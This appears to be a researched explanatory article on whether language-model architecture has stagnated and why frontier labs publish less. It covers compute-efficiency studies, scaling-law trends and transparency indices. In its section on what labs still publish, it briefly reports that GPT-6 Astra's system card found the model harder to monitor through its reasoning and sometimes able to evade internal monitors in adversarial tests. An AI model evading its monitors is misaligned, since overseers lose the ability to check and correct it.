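# Reduced publication by frontier AI labs and the question of whether language-model architecture has stagnated

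## What does it mean to say that language-model architecture has stagnated?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nearly every prominent one since about 2018 has been based on the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Since about 2020, the frontier labs, which train the most capable models, have published less and less about how they build them. The transformer has changed slowly in the work that is still public, and some analysts infer that good architectural ideas are running out. Whether they are right depends on how one measures improvement and on whether the published work still resembles the unpublished work.

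### The transformer and its parts

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a signal for the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token, compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) writes this as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key vector. The feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds each part's output to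 its input (a "residual connection") and rescales the numbers to keep training stable. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The usual design before 2017 was the recurrent network, especially the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM processes text one token at a time, whereas a transformer can process all positions of a training text at once. Vaswani and colleagues built their transformer for translation, with six layers to encode the source sentence and six to produce the target sentence. GPT-type language models keep only the second stack of layers, in which each token draws on itself and the tokens before it.

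Architecture means the structure of this network: the number and width of the layers, the form of attention, the position signal, the normalization, and any routing between parts. It does not include the training text or the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses "model recipe" to mean the architecture plus the optimizer, the initial parameter values, the learning-rate schedule and similar training choices, but not the data.

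The borders between categories such as data and algorithms are partly a matter of convention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) classified synthetic training text as data, but a reader objected that better algorithms produce better synthetic text, so the gain should be credited to algorithms. Much of the disagreement over how fast "algorithms" improve comes from differences in how people classify such gains.

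### How to measure an improvement

The common measure is the compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which an innovation reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a developer needs 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model to a certain test score, and a new form of attention reduces this to 5 × 10²³. The gain is 2, so 10²⁴ operations now achieve what would previously have taken 2 × 10²⁴. Software progress, which many authors call algorithmic progress, is the combined effect of all such gains, whether from architecture, data or training methods.

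Gains from separate improvements do not simply multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured a set of improvements one at a time and found that the product of their gains was 21.7, but the gain from using them all together was 7.9. A gain can also change with the size of the training run, so the paper treats it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f grows with C, the innovation is scale-dependent, and a test on small models will understate its value to a company that trains large ones.

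### The case for stagnation

The usual example is a pair of models released almost six years apart, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The details of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, come from *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a reference collection by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. DeepSeek described DeepSeek-V3 in a technical report (DeepSeek, 2024).

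| | GPT-2 XL (2019) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion, all active | 671 billion, 37 billion active per token |
| Layers | 48 | 61 |
| Longest input | about 1,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Attention | standard multi-head | multi-head latent |
| Position signal | absolute | rotary |
| Feed-forward part | one network per layer | 256 routed experts and one shared expert in most layers |

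DeepSeek's model differs greatly from GPT-2 in scale, but its sequence of operations is much the same. Rotary encoding rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, whereas GPT-2 adds a position vector at the start. Latent attention compresses keys and values into a short vector, which reduces the memory needed to generate text. The largest change is the mixture-of-experts design, which replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts. A router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one additional shared expert always runs. DeepSeek also found a new way to spread the work among the experts, by giving each one a bias that affects only the routing. After a training step, the bias is lowered if the expert received too many tokens and raised if it received too few. Earlier systems balanced the work with a penalty term,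 which could harm performance.

Raschka (2025), in a survey of open models, was struck by how similar GPT-2 and its successors remain, and asked whether developers were "simply polishing the same architectural foundations". DeepSeek places the basic architecture of its own model within the transformer framework, and reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of the time. If closed labs had far better architectures in late 2024, DeepSeek would probably have fallen further behind, since it was working with a publicly documented design. However, comparable scores don't show how much compute each company used to reach them.

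Measurements of individual changes support the same conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, put back older components and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes since 2017 reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2 each, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of 10. Byrnes, who says he is no expert on training language models, estimates a reduction of perhaps a factor of 10 from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and a later correction to the balance between model size and data. He attributes a factor of roughly 3 to mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 to a group of smaller changes and, as a guess, another 2 to techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not covered. The first version of his essay put the total at 3 to 5, but he raised it after readers listed techniques he had missed.

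The claim that nothing has changed since GPT-2 was a fair summary of the main outline in 2024, but it is less accurate now. By November 2026, Raschka's gallery contained many open models that depart further from GPT-2. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026, uses a variant of attention that needs less compute in 69 of its 93 attention layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra relies mostly on Mamba-2 layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. GLM-5.4 sends its data through the middle layers twice. The gallery also includes recent plain transformers, such as a 33-billion-parameter coding model from October 2026, and a new type of layer does not prove a large gain.

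### Small changes and fast progress

Measured software progress is fast, which seems to contradict the idea that architecture has stagnated. In a 2026 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho estimated the rate at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that compounds to a factor of about one million. Ho found it hard to believe that a mixture-of-experts design and some new variants of attention could account for so much, and he offered two explanations.

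One is data. Developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, and they train some models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this makes "algorithmic progress" a misleading name. Patel and Han, working with small models, attribute a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025 to public data and a 3.7-fold gain to public model recipes.

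The other explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. If a developer had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only trained larger models, yearly comparisons with an LSTM would have shown continuous progress without any new ideas. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTM to transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which assumed that gains do not depend on scale, had attributed only about 20% to the transformer.

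Ho considers both explanations important but neither sufficient. The LSTM result rests on an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude of compute. Models also improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does. Fast software progress therefore does not rule out slow architectural progress in the same years.

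### Fishing-out and the returns to research

People who argue that architecture has stagnated suspect fishing-out, the tendency of a research field to yield less per unit of effort as its easier ideas are used up. A reader of Byrnes's essay looked for this pattern in the nanoGPT speedrun, an open contest since May 2024 to train a small GPT-2 to a fixed level of performance in the least time. On logarithmic scales, the record time fell with a slope of −0.80 up to about the twelfth record and a shallower −0.53 after it. The contest uses only one tiny model and one target, so its entrants may run short of ideas while larger models still have room to improve.

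Forecasters express the yield of research as a returns parameter, r. When cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2ʳ. If r is 1, efficiency also doubles. If r is 2, it quadruples, and if r is 0.5, it rises by a factor of about 1.4. Strong fishing-out, in which each discovery makes the next much harder to find, means a low r.

The value of r matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. In the simplest model, the hardware stays fixed and the pace of research rises in proportion to software efficiency. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort quadruples the pace. The next doubling requires twice as much new effort but takes half as long, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long, and the feedback weakens. The threshold is 1, and according to Ho the published estimates lie on both sides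 of it. An analyst who reads a lack of published advances as fishing-out will lean towards a low r and a slow forecast, which would be a mistake if the labs made discoveries and kept them secret. Conversely, attributing gains from larger training runs to research can make r look too high. Ho came to think runaway progress less likely than he had before, mainly because of this second error.

### The objection from secrecy

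Anyone can download GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, so comparing them cannot reveal designs that labs have not disclosed. In 2023, for example, OpenAI called GPT-4 a transformer-style model but withheld further details of its architecture. The observability gap is the difference between the innovations that labs use and those that outsiders know about. If this gap is wide, the public record may no longer represent the frontier.

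The studies behind the stagnation argument do not claim to cover unpublished architectures. Gundlach and colleagues say they did not test "less widely known" innovations, and their study stops at 2023. Patel and Han consider only publicly known changes, and their 2025 recipe comes from OLMo 2, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", many of about 1.2, some of about 2 and occasionally one of about 10. He guessed that together they were worth perhaps 4-fold a year. Byrnes does not believe that estimate, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, and he suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, sees the share of their capacity in use drop from 60% to 40% and then engineers it back to 60%, its staff may count this as a 1.5-fold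 gain, though an outsider would see only a company with more chips. Amodei knows far more than Byrnes about what Anthropic has found, but he gave no list that anyone could check. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives Amodei's account some statistical support, finding that company-specific advantages and shared progress contributed about equally to the efficiency gains of small models. These advantages may come from a company's data as easily as from its architecture.

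### Three claims under one word

People who say that architecture has stagnated may mean that few new ideas exist, that few are published, or that few matter. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

The claim that few new ideas exist covers everything researchers have found, inside and outside the labs. Even if it is true, fishing-out, where the easiest ideas have already been found, is only one possible cause. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling between two ages of research. If he is right, new ideas may have been scarce because the labs put their effort into larger training runs, and a return to research could produce more of them.

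The claim that few ideas are published is about disclosure, and whether it is true depends on which developers it refers to. It is plainly false of the developers in Raschka's gallery, who described dozens of new layer designs in 2026 alone. It is much more plausible for closed labs, but we can't infer from it how many ideas their staff have had.

Whether an idea matters depends on how it is measured. Latent attention saves memory when a model generates text, but a test that counts only training operations doesn't measure that saving. Patel and Han's own figures favour data, but they warn against treating those figures as a judgment of model research. They argue that its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping training stable and memory use manageable as models grew. An innovation can therefore be indispensable at the frontier and still score close to 1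 in a small experiment.

The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues bear most directly on this last claim, and they cover only ideas published up to 2023. A forecaster estimating r needs the returns on all research, including unpublished work. To use these measurements for that estimate, the forecaster has to assume that the ideas labs publish are about as good as the ones they withhold.

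## What have frontier labs stopped publishing, and why?

Whether published ideas can stand in for unpublished ones depends partly on how much the labs hold back. In 2020 OpenAI described its best language model in enough detail for a competitor to copy most of the network. In 2023 it withheld the size of GPT-4, and Google made a similar change within months. In 2025 journalists reported that Google had also begun to delay some of its research papers. Outsiders learn which ideas a lab uses from its model reports and which ideas exist from research papers, so these changes deprive them of different information.

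### OpenAI from GPT-3 to GPT-6

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. For each size, the paper lists the number of layers, the width (the number of entries in each token's vector), the number of attention heads, the batch size and the learning rate. The largest version has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. GPT-3 keeps GPT-2's architecture, except that its layers alternate between ordinary attention and a sparse form in which a token draws mainly on nearby positions. The paper also reports that every version was trained on 300 billion tokens, with a mix of 60% filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive, 22% text from a second web collection, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia.

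With these figures, outsiders could check the design. A layer of this kind with width d has about 4d² parameters in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward network, or 12d² in total. GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, which gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion parameters. The table that turns tokens into vectors accounts for most of the rest of the 175 billion. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens imply about 3 × 10²³ operations. But Brown and colleagues named the book collections only as Books1 and Books2 and did not list their contents.

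OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives too little information for anyone to repeat these calculations. It describes GPT-4 as a transformer-style model trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then tuned using human feedback. It omits further details of the architecture, including model size, and of the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons.

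OpenAI also left GPT-4's training compute out of its graphs. It reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of prediction error, from smaller models that used up to 10,000 times less compute. It fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is training compute and c is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses. On the published graph, it rescaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1, which hides the actual amount. OpenAI credited the accurate prediction to infrastructure and optimization methods that behave predictably at very different scales. It called developing these methods a core part of the project but did not explain how they worked. The methods are part of the model recipe more than the architecture, but they are a clear case of a lab announcing an advance and keeping the details private.

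OpenAI's later documentation is more scattered. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the model series, describes it as a mixture of launch posts, model pages and system cards (documents that mainly report safety tests). The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, has three short paragraphs. In two of them, OpenAI writes that it trained the model on diverse datasets, filtered the data partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach the model to reason before it answers. The third explains how to compare the model's scores with those of older models.

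| | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) | GPT-6 Astra card, section on data and training (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of network | transformer, with its attention pattern | "Transformer-style" | not given |
| Layers and width | 96 layers, width 12,288 | withheld | not given |
| Parameters | 175 billion | withheld | not given |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens from five datasets, with shares | public and licensed data | "diverse datasets" |
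| Training compute | given | withheld | not given |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips | withheld | not given |

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A big bet at that stage could be a new architecture, a new optimizer, better data or a larger run, and the phrase does not distinguish between them. Two months later, OpenAI introduced its current models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, under headings on professional work, computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and price.

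### Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google's practice changed at about the same time as OpenAI's. In 2022, Google described its PaLM model in about as much detail as OpenAI had described GPT-3, including the 118 layers of the 540-billion-parameter version. In its May 2023 report on PaLM 2, it withheld the model's size and architecture. Google has since disclosed a little more about some Gemini models, such as that Gemini 1.5 is a mixture-of-experts. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Google was significantly late in releasing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers raised the issue because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

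Anthropic never fully documented its commercial models, as OpenAI once did. When it opened Claude to customers in March 2023, it did not publish the model's size or structure.

Meta released the parameters of its Llama models, so anyone who downloads them can inspect the architecture, but it became less open about training data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 open releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria on training data, compute and methods. ChatGPT made a first pass through the documents, and both authors checked every score. Llama 1 met 10 of the criteria, Llama 2 met 6 and Llama 3.1 met 8. Meta named Llama 1's data sources and the share of each, but gave only broader descriptions in later reports. It released no technical report for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship, according to Stanford HAI.

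Other developers of open models have also tended to disclose less over time. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases and found that the score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed level in 7. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six entries, and the score for Google's open Gemma models fell from 5 to 4. Only two of the 41 releases met the criterion for reporting the final training run's compute, although some developers gave partial figures.

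Some of these losses may come from careless documentation, because a newer model lost the point if its developer neither repeated a detail given for an earlier model nor said that it still applied. The criteria also don't cover architecture, so the study is evidence that even open developers have become less forthcoming about data and compute, but it doesn't show that they are hiding architecture.

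### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish research papers. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the newspaper, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

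That remark matters to the stagnation argument because Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer with most of the efficiency gains they could account for. If a lab found something comparable today and kept it secret, an outside study would miss the largest source of gains. Still, the remark is one anonymous researcher's guess about a hypothetical decision. The embargo also only delays papers, and six months is short compared with the nine years since the transformer appeared. A greater risk for an analyst is that some papers never pass internal review, and no public figure shows how many.

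Some of the research that DeepMind reportedly held back concerned the shortcomings of existing models rather than new methods. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions research in which Google's own models performed poorly and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding such results protects a company's reputation or its relations with a rival, and has little bearing on whether architectural ideas are running out.

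The rules may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Fortune (2026) cited figures from Zeki, which tracks the movement of AI researchers, showing that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggest that tighter publication rules weakened one of the lab's main attractions, though their only evidence is that the departures coincided with the tighter rules. Because people who change employers take their knowledge with them, an unpublished idea may reach several frontier labs well before the public hears of it.

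### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measure of disclosure is an index that researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have compiled since 2023. It covers foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each one on which a company disclosed enough about its flagship model. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its later use. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers gathered public information on the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, with help from an AI agent.

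The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Only part of that fall reflects a change in companies' behaviour. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, and Stanford CRFM's project summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says they made several of them harder to meet. The set of companies also changed. DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14) were scored for the first time, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49.

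The share of companies that agreed to the researchers' request for a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from information that companies released for the first time in these reports, so a company that stops submitting one can lose points even if its ordinary publications stay the same.

Still, some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. All five faced the same new indicators, so stricter scoring probably doesn't explain all of Meta's and OpenAI's losses, though it could explain most of Google's and Anthropic's.

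The total score is a poor guide to secrecy about architecture. Most of the indicators concern other subjects, so DeepSeek scored only 32 despite publishing a detailed account of its network. The four indicators on model information are more relevant. They cover basic properties such as size and architecture, a more detailed description of the architecture, any models the developer derived the new one from, and the time and compute needed to run it. Stanford CRFM lists six companies that scored zero on all four: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

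So nearly half of the 13 companies, including two of the leading frontier labs, scored zero on every indicator about the make-up of their flagship model. A company can score zero and still disclose some information. It earns the point for basic properties only if it discloses all of them, so OpenAI gets no credit for stating what kinds of input GPT-4 accepts. Mistral also publishes the parameters of some models, but the index counted it among the closed developers. Anthropic scored at least one point in this group of indicators, though not necessarily for architecture. Across the whole index, it satisfied every indicator that OpenAI did except two, on bug bounties and data retention, and some that OpenAI did not.

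### The reasons for secrecy and the replies

Competition is the easiest of the labs' reasons to understand. A lab may run hundreds of expensive experiments to find one useful change, and a rival that reads about the change can adopt it after a few tests. According to The Next Web, the chief executive of the startup Iris.ai said DeepMind's reported rules would stifle innovation. Both the labs and this critic can be right, because a lab can gain from withholding a result that would have helped the whole field.

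The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. According to Stanford CRFM, companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points for disclosing their resources as the rest did, perhaps because corporate customers ask for this information. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, which shows that a company can document a model thoroughly. But IBM does not compete to build the most capable model, so it has less to lose from disclosure.

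The safety argument is that technical details could help someone else build a dangerous model. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI did not explain which details would be dangerous, and it justified withholding everything from the hardware to the data in a single sentence. It acknowledged that transparency has scientific value and planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh that value against competition and safety. More recently, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents the copying of its models as a danger to safety and national security, and argues for protecting their exact reasoning traces. That is a reason to hide some of what a model writes, but it gives little support to secrecy about architecture, because a rival can distil a model from its outputs without knowing how the network works.

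Critics reply that secrecy also harms safety. Stanford HAI calls the sharing of information held inside AI companies an essential public good, which outsiders need for oversight and for reducing harm. Islam and Zaman argue that outsiders cannot tell whether a model's training text included the questions in a test unless they know what that text was. These arguments are strongest for disclosing data, safety tests and the effects of use. A regulator may have little need to know the exact form of attention a model uses, although a researcher measuring architectural progress does need to know it.

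Documentation also takes time, particularly for companies that release several models a year. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers to improve them scored considerably higher, and they concluded that effort has a large influence on the scores. The effort required could explain missing figures on water use or a late model card, but it is a weak explanation for missing architecture details, since Brown and colleagues fitted the main dimensions of all eight GPT-3 models into one small table.

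Legal risk is another plausible motive, though mainly for withholding details about training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case in 2025. A detailed list of data sources could invite similar claims against any developer, while disclosing the number of layers in a network would not.

Of these explanations, competition best fits the labs' silence about architecture, but that silence is only weak evidence that their designs are new. A model's size helps rivals estimate what it costs to run and how far its owner could cut prices, so a company has reason to conceal even an ordinary transformer.

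### What labs still publish

Closed labs still publish a great deal, most of it about how their models behave. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra runs to more than 70 pages and includes tests of robustness, health advice, hallucination and alignment, with separate evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside testing group. Some results are unflattering. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the previous model and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors in adversarial tests.

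The labs also release some details of how they assemble their products. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI named the separate models within the system and matched each to an older model. OpenAI also filled in a summary of GPT-5.2's training content under European Union law. The form has three bands for the amount of text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. OpenAI ticked the highest, which means GPT-5.2's training content included at least 33 times as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. That band has no upper limit, and the form doesn't give the exact shares of training data by source that Brown and colleagues published for GPT-3.

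Developers of open models disclose much more. In Islam and Zaman's sample, developers disclosed the size of the training data and described the training objectives for 37 of the 41 releases. For 14 of them, the developers also published their training code and enough information to reproduce the data. These include the Allen Institute's OLMo models, the latest of which met 17 of the 24 criteria. Researchers can trace a change in such a model to its architecture, data or optimizer, which they cannot do for GPT-6 Astra.

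## What do studies of the public record find, and what can they not see?

Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-6 Astra's architecture, so they estimate architectural progress from the models and methods that developers have described. Some researchers fit a trend to the published results of many models. Others train small models with older and newer components and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same performance. A trend can reflect the effect of a secret technique if the lab that used it reported the model's size, training data and test results, but an experiment can test only techniques that the experimenters know about.

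### A trend across published models

Most later work starts from a figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and eight co-authors published in 2024. They gathered more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from research papers. They judged each model by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, on two collections of Wikipedia articles and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They ran these tests themselves for 25 of the models. They also needed each model's publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. About 231 models had all of these.

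Ho and colleagues then fitted a scaling law, L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, where L is the loss (the logarithm of perplexity), N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. To represent progress, they multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. If a 2020 model does as well as the formula predicts for a 2018 model with twice the parameters and twice the data, those two years of progress had the same effect as quadrupling training compute, which is proportional to N times D.

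They compared about 90 versions of this formula and concluded that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 2 to 22 months. From 2014 to 2023, a halving time of 22 months implies about a 30-fold gain in efficiency, while their central estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain. They did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

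*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain. A residual can be estimated without a list of innovations. If DeepMind used an undisclosed technique in Gopher, its large 2021 model, the technique would still lower Gopher's perplexity for its size, and the trend would include the gain. For the same reason, the residual also includes gains that don't come from architecture, and Ho and colleagues could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data.

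The closed models in Ho and colleagues' data include GPT-3 (2020), Gopher (2021) and DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022). GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude could not qualify in 2023 because their developers did not publish parameter counts. Ho and colleagues sometimes filled in a missing parameter count from an earlier model or another paper, but they mention GPT-4's design only as a rumour. Their trend runs to 2023, but it probably covers the leading closed models only up to 2022. They also left out models that used distillation or automated architecture search, because they expected such models to scale differently.

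Ho and colleagues looked for changes in the pace of progress by comparing the rate before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. They found no clear decline after the transformer appeared. If anything, the rate rose slightly, though they had too little data to detect a modest change. Algorithms accounted for a shrinking share of performance gains, but the researchers thought the most likely reason was faster growth in compute. This is some evidence against early stagnation. However, the latest dividing line is 2020, so the test cannot show whether ideas became scarcer once labs stopped describing their models.

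### Differences between labs

The formula assumes that every lab has equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025) objected in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than academic researchers. He added a term, ε, for the part of a model's algorithmic quality that its date does not explain. An unpublished architecture or better private data would be part of ε.

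If ε is unrelated to scale, it only adds noise. If labs with better algorithms also train on more data, the regression attributes gains from the algorithms to the data and understates progress. If a lab's algorithms are so good that it can lead the market without a huge training run, better algorithms may go with less data, and the regression then overstates progress. Whitfill simulated models whose true rate of progress was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between algorithms and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much labs differ, which he had to assume.

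Whitfill could not settle which case is real, but he found a hint that the estimated trend is too fast. In controlled experiments, the exponent β is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress in using data is calculated by dividing by β, so the higher value would make that progress about nine times slower. Applying the same factor to the whole estimate would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to about 6 years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues had already suggested one possible reason, that most of their models fall in a range of compute where rival scaling laws look alike. Even so, in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

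If the labs with the largest training runs also have the best secret methods, the public trend understates the rate of progress. Whitfill's rough evidence points the other way, so an analyst cannot assume that hidden differences between labs mean progress is faster than the trend shows. One remedy he proposed is to run experiments in which researchers assign both the algorithm and the compute.

### Small experiments with known components

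Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and tested individual components on one with 3.6 million. GPT-3 is about 6,000 times as large as the largest of these models. The final runs took three days on eight graphics chips.

| Change | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each part of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
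| AdamW optimizer instead of SGD, a simpler one | 1.67 |
| Rotary position signal instead of the 2017 version | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU in the feed-forward network | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization, instead of the standard one | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

The gains were smaller in combination. Gundlach and colleagues put back the older activation function, normalization, position signal and learning-rate schedule all at once. The separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as this older one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient, or 2.7 times if they used individual training curves instead of fitted ones. They compare putting back old components to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T.

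Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger effect when they varied the scale. The part of the loss that training can reduce fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.067 for an LSTM and −0.093 for a modern transformer, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The transformer with older components had an exponent of −0.089, close enough to the modern one that they treat the effect of the later changes as independent of scale. But extrapolating that small difference as far as they extrapolate the LSTM's gives a further factor of roughly 2 at 2023 compute budgets.

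At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the budget they assume for 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. The switch to the transformer contributes a factor of 352. The Chinchilla scaling rule of 2022, under which developers increase model size and data equally instead of spending most of their additional compute on size, multiplies that by 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, most of which is a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts that they took from other papers. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule therefore account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and of the two, only the transformer is a change of architecture.

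Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large as Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, though the comparison is loose because the first covers 2014 to 2023 and the second covers 2012 to 2023. Undisclosed methods might explain part of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it could come from data selection, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), a long tail of innovations they did not capture, and error in their own extrapolation. When they varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, and held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, their total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes 22,000, so there may be no difference to explain. Even a perfect match would not rule out secret architectures, because the 22,000 comes from a dataset that could not include GPT-4 or Claude.

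*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example of how larger training runs alone can look like new ideas. It supposes that C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If A is larger than T, C equals T². An analyst who divides C by T to estimate A then gets T, so the measured "algorithmic progress" depends only on training compute. Gundlach and colleagues give a more realistic example, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

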